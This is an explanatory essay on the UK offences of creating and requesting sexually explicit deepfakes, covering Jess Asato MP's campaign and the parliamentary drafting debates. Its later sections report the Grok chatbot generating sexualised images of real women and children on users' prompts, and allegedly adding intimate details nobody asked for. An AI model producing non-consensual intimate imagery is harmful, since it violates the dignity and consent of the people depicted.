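# Jess Asato and the crime of creating sexually explicit deepfakes

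## What Jess Asato has argued about making sexual deepfakes

Jess Asato, the Labour MP for Lowestoft, campaigns against sexually explicit deepfakes, which are realistic images or videos, made with software, that falsely show a real person naked or in a sexual act. She supports making it a crime to create such an image of an adult without consent, and not only to share one. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made creating one an offence in England and Wales, and the offence came into force on 6 February 2026. It was included in the Bill largely because of pressure from Baroness Charlotte Owen, a Conservative peer. In a debate carried by Westminster Brief, a government speaker doubted that the offence would have been there without her, but thought the government's version of a second, related offence was better than her original. Asato has campaigned mostly against nudification tools, which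 are apps, websites and features that turn a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude or sexualised image.

Before winning her seat in July 2024, Asato worked for SafeLives, a domestic abuse charity, and headed policy and public affairs at the children's charity Barnardo's, according to the author's note on her article for the Labour campaign group Progress, *To Deliver on Targets of Halving VAWG in a Decade* (VAWG stands for violence against women and girls). In December 2025 she told the Commons that she had become the Health Secretary's adviser on VAWG, in remarks reproduced in Beyond the Vote's *Speeches by Asato*.

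### The law in 2024

When Asato entered Parliament, the law treated deepfakes of adults and of children differently. The Online Safety Act 2023 had made it a crime to share an intimate image of an adult without consent, whether the image was real or fake. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *The Revenge Porn Helpline Reveals 106% Increase in Reports* explains that this offence took effect on 31 January 2024 and that prosecutors no longer had to prove an intent to cause distress. It was not a crime to make a fake nude of an adult and keep it. If the person shown was under 18, making, sharing and possessing the image were all crimes under child protection statutes that long predate the technology.

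*The new face of digital abuse* (2024), a report by the children's online safety non-profit Internet Matters, says that in 2024 the previous government announced an offence of creating sexual deepfakes of adults, but ran out of time before the election. It adds that Labour promised such an offence in its manifesto, then left it out of that summer's King's Speech.

The Commons and the Lords must both debate a bill and agree on a single text before it can receive royal assent and become an Act, so amendments may pass back and forth between the two Houses. A provision has no legal force until its commencement date, which can be months after royal assent.

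### What Asato said, from 2024 to 2026

The Progress article dates from the last ten weeks of 2024, since Asato cites polling that Internet Matters published on 22 October. She correctly wrote that sharing a deepfake of a non-consenting adult was illegal, and that for images of children the law also covered creation and possession. She wanted ministers to close the loophole that left the tools for making deepfakes legal, but she did not ask for an offence of creating deepfakes of adults or mention that none existed.

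In a Westminster Hall debate on children's online safety on 26 November 2024, Asato misstated the law. She told MPs that creating and sharing nude deepfakes "of children or non-consenting adults is illegal", according to the transcript in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety*. For deepfakes of adults, only sharing was illegal at the time. Her mistake may have come from loose wording by Internet Matters, whose research she cited in the same speech. Its report describes nudification tools as legal to use on adults so long as the images are consensual and not shared, which a reader could easily take to mean that creating them without consent was already a crime. The mistake hardly affected her call that day for a ban on the tools, but it obscured the gap in the law that the creation offence would later fill.

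The government announced the new offence of creating sexually explicit deepfakes on 7 January 2025. Jacques (2025) reported in *Government crackdown on sexually explicit 'deepfakes'* that creating such images of under-18s was already illegal and that the new offence would cover adults. Two days later, Asato told the Commons that she was "particularly glad" of the announcement. Judging by Parallel Parliament's *Violence against Women and Girls Debate* (2025), the remark takes up a sentence or two of a long speech on child sexual abuse, funding for victims' services and violent pornography, and she then turned immediately to nudification tools and the app stores that carry them. Ministers first planned to put the offence in the Crime and Policing Bill but later moved it to the Data (Use and Access) Bill to save time, according to a government letter published by UK Parliament.

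Asato probably also wrote LabourList's *Nudification apps facilitate digital sexual assault*, from July 2025, though her authorship is unconfirmed. The writer recalls campaigning with children's charities for age checks on pornography, and repeats the Progress article's statistics and some of its phrasing. The Data Act had passed by then but its creation offence was not yet in force, so the writer was accurate in saying that Labour "is making it a criminal offence" to create sexually explicit deepfakes without consent. The writer again calls for a ban on the tools.

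Asato made her clearest statement on the creation offence in January 2026, after somebody used AI to alter a photograph of her. On 12 January she told the Commons that she had been "stripped into a bikini by AI on X". She welcomed a government announcement on nudification tools and asked for AI watermarking and a way to mark pictures as not to be altered. The exchange, in Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Liz Kendall and Jess Asato* (2026), contains nothing on the creation offence. She raised the offence herself the next day, in a radio interview reported by Oak (2026) in *Lowestoft MP says AI-generated images left her feeling "powerless"*. She named the Data Act, described it as criminalising the creation of intimate images without consent, and called on ministers to bring that part of it into force quickly. Parliament had passed the provision about seven months earlier, and it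 took effect 24 days after the interview was published. Other MPs were also pressing the government over X at the time, so the timing does not show how much influence Asato had.

By June 2026 the offence was in force, and she was suing Elon Musk's company xAI over the bikini images, as Deccan Chronicle's *UK Lawmaker Says She Is Suing Elon Musk's Company* (2026) reported. On a podcast that month she counted the creation offence as a victory but said more was needed. Linnecar (2026), in *Lowestoft MP speaks alongside other women on deepfake images*, reports that she wanted British law to cover manipulation tools used abroad when they affect people in the UK, and that she praised Denmark's plan to give people a form of copyright over their own image. She also argued that the law would not be enough without a change in attitudes. Some evidence supports this: in a survey of 1,700 people, summarised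 in NPCC's *Police warn of rising threat from sexual deepfakes* (2025), one in four saw nothing wrong with creating and sharing sexual deepfakes without consent, or felt neutral about it.

### The reasons

Asato's reasons do not all support the same law. Her argument about consent applies most directly to making an image. Oak reports that when people told her a bikini picture was not sexual, she answered that it becomes so "when you have digitally stripped a woman". On this view, the wrong is altering someone's body without permission, however much clothing the software leaves on. That wrong is done before anyone else sees the image, so it justifies punishing creation even if the image is never shared. The argument also covers more images than the offence she wanted in force, which is limited to those that appear to show a person in an intimate state.

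Asato told Oak that the real violation was the thought that somebody might see the deepfake and believe it was her. Teenagers told Internet Matters much the same. In its survey, 55% thought a nude deepfake of them would be worse than a real nude image, 12% disagreed and the rest were unsure. The majority was larger among girls (60%) than boys (51%). But the survey asked about a deepfake "created and shared", so it cannot separate the harm of making one from the harm of sharing it. The Progress article keeps that wording, but the LabourList article drops "and shared" and so presents the finding as evidence about creation alone, which the survey did not collect. The focus groups are more relevant to creation. One girl worried that "there could literally be one out right now" without anyone knowing. A person can have that fear without proof that an image has been shared, simply because they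 know such images are easy to make.

Asato also argues that people make these images to drive women out of public life. She described being told that anyone who objects to digital manipulation should not be in public life, and on the podcast she called the practice "the opposite of freedom of speech". For *Who Gets Deepfaked?*, Shultz (2026) audited 5,872 sitting members of national parliaments in the European Union and found that one in fourteen women was depicted in deepfake pornography or associated with it, compared with one in five hundred men. Institutional prominence increased exposure. These findings support Asato's claim about who suffers, but they do not establish the makers' motives or show that women withdrew as a result. An image can only intimidate a woman who learns that it exists, so the silencing argument is strongest against sharing and threats to share.

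Asato's most frequent argument is that sexual deepfakes harm girls. This is her weakest argument for the creation offence, because making a sexual deepfake of a child was already a crime, but it does support her case against the tools. She said in Westminster Hall that children were being set up "to be harmed and to be criminalised". A boy who runs a classmate's photograph through an app that advertises to him on social media has committed a serious offence, and a law against users does not stop the app from advertising.

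Her comparison with zombie knives, large ornamented blades styled after horror films, is part of the same argument. She said nobody would ban possession of the knives without also banning their sale. The parallel is imperfect because a knife ban covers the same object for buyer and seller, whereas the law on deepfakes prohibited certain images but not the software that produces them. Still, the comparison explains her priorities, since she treated the offences against users as half of a policy that also needed to cover suppliers. Shultz gives some support to this view, finding that countries with laws aimed specifically at deepfakes showed no lower exposure among their politicians, which Shultz attributes to weak enforcement. Rules that begin with taking an image down also cannot reach one that somebody makes on their own device.

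### The figures

Asato has repeatedly cited a figure of 99%, but she has applied it to different things. In the Progress article, she wrote that 99% of nude deepfakes "made" show women and girls. In January 2025 she said that women appear in 99% of images created on the apps, and in the January 2026 interview she said the same of images uploaded to them. The figure comes from a 2023 report by Security Hero, which Euronews (2023) described as a website offering protection from online identity fraud. Its analysts examined 95,820 deepfake videos and concluded that 99% of the individuals targeted in deepfake pornography were women. Because they counted people in videos that had surfaced online, and not uploads to apps or images that users make and keep, the figure cannot describe the private creation that the new offence covers.

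The narrower claim is better supported. FactCheckNI, a fact-checking organisation in Northern Ireland, found that the report supports a statement that 99% of victims of deepfake pornography are women. Newer counts, which cover politicians, give a slightly smaller share. Shultz identified 138 women and nine men (94% women) and, after adjusting for age, prominence and other factors, estimated that women's risk was 33 times that of men. *Targeted and Ignored* (Shultz, Heumann and colleagues, 2026) identified 46 women and four men in the European Parliament. Both audits include politicians whose names or portraits merely appear on pages linking to a nudification tool. Only eight members of the European Parliament, all women, had manipulated sexual imagery live online.

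The 400% figure is less secure, because sources use it for different things. The Progress article says deepfake sexual content online has risen by over 400% since 2017. That figure probably comes from the Revenge Porn Helpline, a British service for adult victims. Dawn's *Britain to make sexually explicit 'deepfakes' a crime* cites the helpline's data for a rise of that size in image-based abuse using deepfakes, but abuse known to a helpline is not a measure of everything online. The LabourList article gives a 400% rise "in the first half of this year", which matches a release from the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds and removes child sexual abuse material. IWF (2025) counted 210 webpages with AI-generated child abuse imagery in the first half of 2025, up from 42 in the same months of 2024. That fivefold increase has no bearing on adults, and the material was already illegal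 to make. Internet Matters also cites 400%, for growth in deepfake sexual content between 2022 and 2023, and the police chiefs' council gives 1,780% for 2019 to 2024. The growth is clearly rapid, but its rate depends on what is counted.

The figure of half a million children is the best documented of the three. Internet Matters found that 13% of teenagers aged 13 to 17 had some experience with a nude deepfake, and scaled this up to 529,632 across the UK. The polling company questioned 1,000 children aged 9 to 17, so the estimate rests on fewer than 1,000 teenagers, and sampling error alone could move it by 80,000 or more in either direction. "Experience" also covers several things. About 6% had come across a nude deepfake online, 2% had sent or received one, and another 5% had used a nudification app or knew somebody who had. Asato's phrase "some experience" is therefore fair, but the LabourList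 writer's "come into contact with" the images is slightly inaccurate, because a teenager can know someone who has used an app without seeing any images. Boys reported experience twice as often as girls, 18% to 9%. The estimate indicates how far the practice has spread among teenagers, but it doesn't measure how many girls have been victims.

### Intent and requests

Asato has no known position on two questions that shaped the creation offence: whether prosecutors should have to prove a purpose such as causing distress, and whether asking another person to make the image should also be a crime. Both were still under debate when she welcomed the government's announcement in January 2025, and her speech that week addressed neither. SWGfL, the charity that operates the Revenge Porn Helpline, asked in *Revenge Porn Helpline Welcomes New Legislation* for an offence based on consent, with no need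 to prove motive, and for an explicit ban on solicitation.

The Data Bill had its Commons second reading on 12 February 2025 (Parallel Parliament, *Second Reading*, 2025). No speech by Asato on that Bill is known, although the 452 contributions that Beyond the Vote lists for her in this Parliament may include a short intervention. Her two speeches on the Crime and Policing Bill are mainly about pornography (Parallel Parliament, *All 2 Jess Asato contributions to the Crime and Policing Bill 2024-26*). She also proposed in them that performers should be able to withdraw their consent after publication. Her remarks about the bikini picture would be consistent with an offence that requires no proof of motive, but she made them about a year after the Lords had debated the point, and it was Owen who argued against an intent requirement.

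## How the creation offence came to rest on consent rather than intent

The first proposed creation offence depended on motive. On 16 April 2024 the Conservative government announced, in the press release *Government cracks down on ‘deepfakes’ creation* (2024), that it would amend its Criminal Justice Bill to punish anyone who made a sexually explicit deepfake of an adult without consent in order to cause alarm, humiliation or distress. The maker would be guilty even if they did not plan to share the image, and would face an unlimited fine. The same release proposed an offence of taking a real intimate photograph without consent. Unlike the deepfake offence, the basic form of this offence required no proof of motive. The Bill fell at the 2024 election.

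The Conservative amendment probably went further than the announcement and also covered images made for sexual gratification. Labour's draft of January 2025 covered them, and the barrister Imogen Sadler describes that draft as a copy of the Conservative one in *Unfounded human rights concerns thwart protection from deepfake pornography*.

### Owen's drafts

Owen left motive out of the offence in her private member's bill, a bill introduced by an individual member that seldom becomes law without government support. UK Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL]*, printed in September 2024, would have made it an offence to digitally create a sexually explicit image of somebody without their consent, unless the maker reasonably believed they had consented. Courts could have imprisoned offenders and ordered them to delete every copy. Owen also wanted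 to widen the definition of an intimate image to cover anything a reasonable person would consider sexual by its nature, including pictures of clothed women altered to show semen, but the 2025 Act does not contain that extension.

Peers debated the bill on 13 December 2024. In Parallel Parliament's *Non-Consensual Sexually Explicit Images and Videos (Offences) Bill [HL] Debate* (2024), Owen said an offence based on consent would spare victims the burden of proving why someone had made the image. Lord Ponsonby, the justice minister in the Lords, replied that victims never carry that burden, because the police and the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) must prove the case. He declined to support the bill but promised government legislation in the same session of Parliament.

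Four days later, a similar offence appeared in Owen's name in the amendment paper for the Data Bill's Grand Committee, where peers examine a bill in detail. Under this version, in UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, it did not matter whether the maker had obtained the original material with consent. A woman who had willingly sent a man a holiday photograph would still be a victim if he turned it into a nude.

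### The government's change of mind

On 22 January 2025 the government tabled its own draft for Report, the next stage in the Lords. The text, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, contained two offences. A person would commit the first by creating a sexual image without consent and with the intention of causing the person shown alarm, distress or humiliation. They would commit the second by creating one for anyone's sexual gratification, including their own, without consent or a reasonable belief in it. Both offences carried only a fine and covered only images showing sexual activity or exposed genitals, anus or breasts.

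The courts minister, Sackman (2025, *Government amendment at report stage*), told a Commons committee that the draft would criminalise "culpable" creation, including an image made as a joke to humiliate someone. Ministers abandoned that draft within days. In the Lords, Ponsonby moved the amendment only to open the debate, then withdrew it and promised a new version with "no additional intent element". He said the government had considered further evidence and now agreed that consent was the right basis. Durham University credits the change to a proposal drafted by Owen and Clare McGlynn, a law professor there who studies image-based abuse.

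The new version came at Third Reading, the last main stage in the Lords, on 5 February 2025. It became section 66E, and its core elements did not change again. It used the definition of an intimate state already in force for the sharing offence, a wider definition than the January one. In the Commons, the Technology Secretary, Peter Kyle, promised to work with Owen on the drafting, according to Parallel Parliament. From then on, the arguments about creation concerned the defence, the punishment and what should happen to the images.

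### What prosecutors must prove

Section 66E, in the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, has three elements: the defendant intentionally created a purported intimate image of another person, that person did not consent to its creation, and the defendant did not reasonably believe that the person had consented. The word "intentionally" describes the act of creating the image, not the reason for it. In deciding whether a belief was reasonable, a court must consider all the circumstances, including any steps the defendant took to find out whether the person consented.

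The image must look like a photograph or film, so an ordinary cartoon falls outside the offence. It must also appear to show an adult in an intimate state. Ponsonby said this covers sexual acts, intimate parts that are bare or covered only by underwear, and someone using a toilet. He did not mention swimwear, so it is doubtful whether the picture of Asato in a bikini would qualify. The offence excludes edits to a real photograph that do not add another person or any intimate detail not already visible. Changing the background of a real nude is therefore not creation, though sharing the result without consent could still be a crime.

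Only magistrates' courts try the offence. The maximum sentence is six months in prison, a fine, or both. The maximum prison term would rise to 51 weeks if ministers brought an unused provision of the Criminal Justice Act 2003 into force.

Magistrates must normally receive a case within six months of the crime, which would prevent many prosecutions over images made in secret. Owen wanted the six months to run from the day the victim learned of the image. Ponsonby pointed out that some victims never find out, and that courts had convicted men of upskirting women who did not know about it. The Act instead gives prosecutors six months from the time they have enough evidence, with an outer limit of three years from the offence. This helps where police find images of a woman who does not know they exist, but a victim who discovers a deepfake four years after it was made is too late, though she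 would have been in time under Owen's wording.

### One image and four makers

Suppose four men each use a nudification tool to make the same realistic nude image of a woman they know, without her consent. One wants to humiliate her, one wants sexual gratification, one calls it a joke and one calls it satire. None of them shares the image.

| Version | To humiliate | For gratification | As a joke | As claimed satire |
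|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative announcement, April 2024 | Guilty | Not guilty as announced, though the amendment probably covered him | Guilty only if he meant to alarm, distress or humiliate her | Same test as the joker |
| Owen's bill and Committee amendment, late 2024 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless he proves a reasonable excuse | Guilty unless he proves a reasonable excuse |
| Government draft, January 2025 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty only if he meant to alarm, distress or humiliate her | Same test as the joker |
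| Government text at Third Reading, February 2025 | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless he proves a reasonable excuse | Guilty unless he proves a reasonable excuse |
| Text the Lords sent to the Commons | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty, subject to any human-rights argument |
| Section 66E as passed | Guilty | Guilty | Guilty unless he proves a reasonable excuse | Guilty unless he proves a reasonable excuse |

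The first two men could also plead a reasonable excuse wherever the defence exists, but it is hard to imagine one that a court would accept. The joker's case shows most clearly what the change achieved. Sackman's example was a joke meant to humiliate, but the January draft required an intention to humiliate the woman in the picture. A man who made the image to amuse himself, and never expected her to find out, could say he did not intend her to feel anything. Somebody who makes a deepfake of a friend out of curiosity, an example Sadler gives, would also have escaped both January offences, although the effect on the friend is the same.

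### The argument over motive

The gap in the January draft was fairly narrow on paper, since most people who make sexual images of women they know presumably do so for gratification or to hurt them, but those motives are hard to prove. McGlynn argued that the older law on sharing intimate images had discouraged police from investigating at all because it required proof of intent to cause distress. If officers expect to need evidence of a man's private purpose, they may drop a complaint before any prosecutor sees it. Ponsonby's answer to Owen about the burden of proof was legally correct but did not address this problem. Parliament had already removed the need to prove motive from the basic sharing offence, so the January draft would also have made creation harder to prosecute than sharing.

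Sadler explains the legal distinction by comparing two kinds of arson. For the basic offence, prosecutors need only prove that the defendant set the fire intentionally or recklessly. For the aggravated offence, they must also prove that the defendant intended to endanger life or was reckless about doing so. She argues that creating a deepfake should resemble the basic offence because the act itself does the harm. She goes too far in suggesting that victims would have had to demonstrate their distress at trial, since the January draft required proof of the maker's intent, not the victim's feelings.

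A more basic objection was that making an image should not be a crime in itself. In 2022 the Law Commission, which independently reviews the law of England and Wales, had advised against such an offence because it would be hard to enforce and sharing causes the most serious harm. Owen put its position more bluntly in Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*, saying the Commission had not thought the harm of creation serious enough to criminalise.

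McGlynn's best reply is a comparison with voyeurism. The law already punishes a man who secretly films a woman undressing, even if she never finds out and he shows nobody. McGlynn regards a sexual deepfake as a new way of doing the same thing. The comparison isn't exact, because a voyeur observes something real, but it shows that criminal law can recognise a sexual wrong before anyone shares an image. She also argued that a woman who knows a deepfake of her exists will experience it as a threat, even if the maker says nothing, because he can send the file to anyone in seconds.

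On enforcement, McGlynn accepted that makers are hard to identify and often live abroad, but she answered that many crimes are hard to prosecute and that a law can still change behaviour. Her most useful evidence is that the largest deepfake pornography site blocked British visitors after the April 2024 announcement, before any creation offence existed. She also cited a survey in which most people who admitted image-based abuse said criminal penalties would have deterred them best. This evidence is weaker because people are poor judges of what would have stopped them, and the survey was not about deepfakes people keep to themselves.

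Some objectors compared a private deepfake to a sexual fantasy, which the law leaves alone. McGlynn replied that a fantasy stays in someone's head, but a deepfake is a file that its maker can share, lose or have stolen. She also asked why a man's interest in the fantasy should outweigh a woman's control over her sexual identity. Her first point is persuasive on risk, but on its own it would justify punishing careless storage as much as creation. Only her second point, about consent, can justify an offence that applies even to a perfectly secure file. The fantasy comparison gave little support to the intent requirement anyway, because the January draft already covered images made for gratification.

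The free-expression objection had more influence. According to Sadler, the Sunday Times reported that ministers had thought an intent requirement necessary to comply with Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. McGlynn argued that Article 10 is not absolute, that sexual deepfakes are abuse with little claim to protection as speech, and that the fear of them drives women out of public debate. Sadler cited a precedent in which the European Court of Human Rights upheld an artist's conviction in Switzerland over sexually explicit paintings, although no living person's consent was at issue. Ministers gave up the intent requirement but cited Article 10 again to justify the reasonable-excuse defence.

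### Reasonable excuse

Owen's bill and her Committee amendment both contained a defence of reasonable excuse. She turned against it after Lord Pannick, a crossbench peer and leading barrister, pointed out the problem to her at Report. At Third Reading she proposed removing it from the government's text, and the Lords agreed. The Commons put the defence back in committee on 4 March 2025.

The government made its fullest case in a letter to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Response to the letter dated 28 February* (Bryant, 2025). Bryant explained that the offence covered fake images of a person on the toilet or in boxer shorts as well as explicit ones. A professional artist might make such an image of a politician as satire. The politician would obviously not consent, so the artist could not claim to believe otherwise. Sharing the image might be lawful, because the sharing offence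 has its own reasonable-excuse defence, so it would be odd to criminalise making it. Bryant also mentioned "red-team" testers, who try to make an AI system produce forbidden images to find weaknesses in its safeguards.

Pannick answered that existing law already protected the satirist, and Owen read his answer to the Lords in May. Ministers had said of other offences that prosecutors' discretion was enough to prevent breaches of the Convention. Courts must also interpret legislation compatibly with Convention rights so far as possible, so an artist on trial could rely on Article 10 directly. Bryant had already rejected the argument about prosecutors' discretion. He wrote that a decision to prosecute is very hard to challenge in court, and that prosecutors should not have to decide whether political satire deserves protection. He wanted the artist to be able to argue for that protection in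 open court.

Bryant has the stronger argument on satire, since a written defence is clearer than asking a judge to read one into the law. But his example supports a much narrower defence than the one in the Act. He accepted that non-consensual explicit images receive less protection under Article 10 and that their makers would almost never have an excuse, yet the defence covers those images too. The problem also arose partly because the definition of an intimate state was widened, since the January draft did not cover a politician in boxer shorts.

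Other peers thought the defence too generous, according to Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL] Debate*. Baroness Chakrabarti said that nobody would propose a reasonable-excuse defence to sexual assault. Baroness Kennedy feared that defendants would waste the courts' time with claims about art or sex education. Baroness Cash had some sympathy with the Article 10 argument but thought the wording too broad. Owen proposed a defence limited to software testing and reasonable political satire, and said that testers could use pictures of people who had consented. Ponsonby refused, saying that the technology was changing too quickly for Parliament to list every legitimate case and that a limited defence might still fail a legal challenge.

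The dispute ended in a compromise on 12 May 2025. The general defence stayed, and the defendant must prove on the balance of probabilities that he had a good reason. In return, the Act requires the Secretary of State to review how the defence works and publish a report within two years of the offence taking effect (by 5 February 2028). Owen worried that even if the review found abusers escaping conviction, there might be no bill available to change the law.

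### Prison

The government wanted a fine as the only punishment. Ponsonby argued that prosecutors would usually charge creation alongside other offences, such as threatening to share the image, which already carried prison sentences. This argument did not apply to the case the new offence was meant to cover, where somebody makes an image but neither shares it nor threatens to. Owen described a woman who discovers that her partner has made deepfakes of her. Even though he may never have threatened her, she lives with a man who could send them to anyone.

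Owen also asked why taking an intimate photograph without consent should carry a possible prison sentence if creating a fake one did not. Baroness Butler-Sloss, a former senior judge, doubted that a fine would deter the very rich, or people with no money to pay it. Ponsonby did not change his position, so Owen forced a vote. The Act contains her wording almost exactly, and magistrates can now imprison someone for creating a deepfake even if they never share it.

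### Deleting the images

Owen's concern about deletion came from a case at the Revenge Porn Helpline. A woman's former partner had faced charges for sharing intimate images of her, and police then told her they had to return his devices with the images still on them. Owen's bill would have let courts order an offender to delete all copies, including printed copies and any in cloud storage or messaging accounts.

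Ministers first replied that courts could already make a deprivation order, which takes away property that an offender used to commit a crime. Such an order is hard to apply to creation because the image is the product of the crime, not a tool for committing it. The Act therefore requires courts to treat the image, "and anything containing it", as used for the offence, so a court can take both the picture and the laptop that holds it.

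The result is weaker than what Owen asked for in two ways. Courts may take the images but do not have to, and they have seldom used such powers. Owen cited figures from Refuge, a domestic abuse charity, showing that courts took the images from offenders in only 3% of cases that ended in conviction for image-based abuse. Ponsonby shared her frustration and said that judges were looking at the sentencing guidelines. The Act also does not mention cloud storage, and taking a man's laptop does not remove copies from an online account he can open on another device. When Owen asked whether deletion would extend to cloud storage, Ponsonby said that this was the intention but that the matter was "extremely complex".

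## Asking another person, or a chatbot, to make the image

The creation offence punishes whoever makes the image, but a man who wants a deepfake of a woman he knows can upload a clothed photograph of her to a forum and have a stranger in another country make a nude from it. He has not made the image himself, and British police can seldom reach the stranger. In the Third Reading debate, published on Parallel Parliament, Owen read out requests of this kind that campaigners had collected. One man wanted a woman "done" partly because she had "a huge ego and this will humble her". Another invited strangers to do whatever they liked to a woman, so long as they degraded her. Owen said most of the others were far more extreme.

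### The government's first answer

Ministers first pointed to the general criminal law. In a written answer of 29 January 2025, published as the Ministry of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Sackman said that people who ask for a deepfake might be guilty under sections 44 to 46 of the Serious Crime Act 2007, which punish encouraging or assisting a crime even if nobody goes on to commit it. Those sections apply to almost every offence, so they would cover deepfakes as soon as the creation offence took effect. But Sackman said the government wanted "to go further" and would add provisions at a later stage of the Data Bill.

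The 2007 Act is weakest when the maker is abroad. If somebody in England encourages conduct in another country, the Act generally applies only if English courts could try that conduct or the other country also treats it as a crime. If the maker lives somewhere with no law against making deepfakes of adults, the person who asked may not have encouraged a crime. Lord Pannick told peers that makers are often outside the jurisdiction, so the law had to deter the people in Britain who ask them. Owen wanted the Bill to state that the maker's location and identity were irrelevant, and that the offence was complete even if no image was made.

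By Third Reading on 5 February, the dispute was mostly about timing. Ponsonby had accepted that soliciting should be an offence wherever the maker was and whether or not an image resulted. He wanted the government's legislative drafters to work on the text first, and promised to add the offence in the Commons. Owen replied that she had raised the issue the previous July and was disappointed that ministers still needed longer. Pannick saw no reason for the Lords to wait when everyone agreed on the substance. Owen moved her own amendments that day, but the government's version became law, and it uses "requesting" instead of "soliciting".

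### What counts as a request

Section 66F, in Part 7 of the 2025 Act, makes it a crime to intentionally request a purported intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent. The request may be general, so "do whatever you want" could be enough if the context makes the meaning plain. It may be made to one person or to anyone who reads it. Conduct can also count as a request, such as accepting an offer to make an image or meeting the offer's conditions.

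The woman must have consented to both the request and its audience. If she lets her partner ask one friend to make a fake nude of her, the partner still may not post the same request on a public forum. A second form of the offence covers asking that an image, if anyone makes it, include or leave out some detail. A man who suggests a pose in a thread somebody else started is therefore guilty too.

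The offence of requesting an image applies whether or not anyone makes it, and wherever in the world the person asked is. The penalty, time limits and reasonable-excuse defence are the same as for creating one. Courts can take away any image of the woman that the offender obtained through his request, even if it is not the one he asked for, along with the device that holds it.

Parliament limited the liability of people other than the requester. Nobody can be guilty under sections 45 or 46 of the Serious Crime Act of encouraging or assisting a request. Those sections cover people who believe their conduct will help a crime, whether or not they intend it to. The exclusion could protect someone who runs a forum knowing that members post requests there, although he might still be liable for assisting the creation of the images.

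### How Grok brought the law into force

The Act received royal assent on 19 June 2025 and let ministers decide when these offences would start, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data (Use and Access) Act including new intimate image-related offences* (2025). Asked in July when they would take effect, the government answered "in due course", according to the Ministry of Justice's *Intimate Image Abuse* (2025). It had still not set a date at the end of the year. The law firm Wiggin's *Non-consensual Intimate Images* (2026) notes that some critics accused ministers of delaying, and says the controversy over Grok prompted the government to act.

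Grok is a chatbot made by xAI and built into X (formerly Twitter). Around the new year, users found that they could reply to a woman's photograph with an instruction such as "put her in a bikini" and get an altered picture back. The barrister Peykova (2026), in *Grok around and find out. Or not*, quotes worse prompts, including one to replace a woman's outfit with dental floss. The usual estimate of scale comes from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Computer Weekly's *Lucie Audibert, solicitor in MP Jess Asato’s Grok case* (2026) reports it as three million sexualised images, 23,000 of them depicting children, in the 11 days before X restricted the feature to paying users. "Sexualised" covers more than the Act does, so many of these images would not have been criminal to make even if the offence had been in force.

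On 12 January 2026 the Technology Secretary, Liz Kendall, told the Commons that the offences of creating and requesting intimate images would come into force "this week" (Hansard, *Social Media*, 2026). A minister signed *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* that Thursday, 15 January, but the regulations set the start date at 6 February. On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account from editing pictures of real people into bikinis. A day later the separate Grok app and website were still producing nude images of real people, according to reports collected by Futurism (2026).

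Kendall also promised to make creation a priority offence under the Online Safety Act, which would require platforms to act against it proactively. Sharing intimate images was already a priority offence. Three days after the creation offence took effect, Peters (2026) wrote in *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation* that the government "has moved to designate" it as a priority offence, which leaves it unclear whether the change was complete.

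### Whether the pictures of Asato show an "intimate state"

Asato posted on 6 January that using AI to strip women without consent was a form of sexual assault. Users began prompting Grok for pictures of her the following weekend. Tech Times UK's *MP Who Campaigned Against AI Porn Says Grok Generated Sexualised Images* (2026) describes images that put her in a bikini and exaggerated her breasts, and one that showed her in a kitchen, pregnant with quintuplets. It also describes a video in which a group of men surrounded her, drugged her with chloroform and lifted her skirt. The video contained no nudity.

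Section 66D of the *Sexual Offences Act 2003* determines whether any of these is an intimate image. It covers the sexual acts, toilet scenes and bare or underwear-covered parts that Ponsonby listed. It also covers anything else the person is doing that a reasonable person would consider sexual, and genitals, buttocks or breasts visible through wet or transparent clothing. It excludes anything "of a kind ordinarily seen in public", other than breastfeeding.

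An ordinary bikini picture probably falls outside the definition. A bikini leaves part of the breasts and buttocks bare, so the image may meet the basic test, and it covers about as much as underwear. But people wear bikinis on public beaches, and the exception for what is ordinarily seen in public seems to be meant for that. Exaggerating the breasts would not obviously change the answer. A transparent bikini or a sexual pose might, since neither is ordinarily seen in public. Peykova thinks the sharing offence covers Grok edits that put a woman in her underwear or in dental floss, which is consistent with the wording, but she does not discuss ordinary swimsuits.

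A picture that mocks a woman MP by showing her heavily pregnant in a kitchen may be misogynistic, but it is not an intimate image unless it shows her undressed or includes something sexual.

The video has the best chance of qualifying. If the lifted skirt reveals underwear, the video shows intimate parts covered only by underwear, which people do not ordinarily see in public. Otherwise, prosecutors would have to argue that Asato appears to be taking part in a sexual act. A reasonable person might well see men drugging a woman and pulling up her clothes as a sexual act, but "participating or engaging" is an odd way to describe an unconscious victim's role. The definition has no separate category for images of sexual violence without nudity.

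The video also raises a difficulty about intention, because the creation offence requires the user to have created an intimate image intentionally. JURIST's *UK lawmaker suing Musk's xAI to stop Grok generating sexualized images* (2026) reports Asato's allegation that Grok built the video from a television interview and added details no user had requested, including the pulling up of her clothing. If that is right, it helps her civil claim against xAI, but it would also help the user in a criminal court, where he could say that he asked for something cruel and that the software made it intimate.

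### The grey area

Kendall told MPs that the material circulating on X was illegal, and her examples included women "in bikinis, tied up and gagged, with bruises and covered in blood". When she described the sharing offence more exactly, she mentioned people in their underwear, not swimwear. The Conservative shadow secretary answered that some of the imagery "sits in a legal grey area" and that plenty of it was repugnant but not criminal. The shadow secretary's view of the plain bikini pictures was closer to the text of the Act. Kendall's claim was stronger for the more violent pictures, though whether those were illegal also depends on what each one shows.

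Asato answers with the argument about consent that she had made in January. According to the Associated Press (2026), she told reporters in June that nobody could walk up to her in the street, strip her and put her in a bikini. The comparison exposes a weakness in the definition. The exception for things seen in public makes sense for a genuine photograph, because without it a holiday snap taken on a beach could count as an intimate image. But the exception also protects someone who makes a fake image of a woman in a bikini, even though she never chose to wear it in public or anywhere else.

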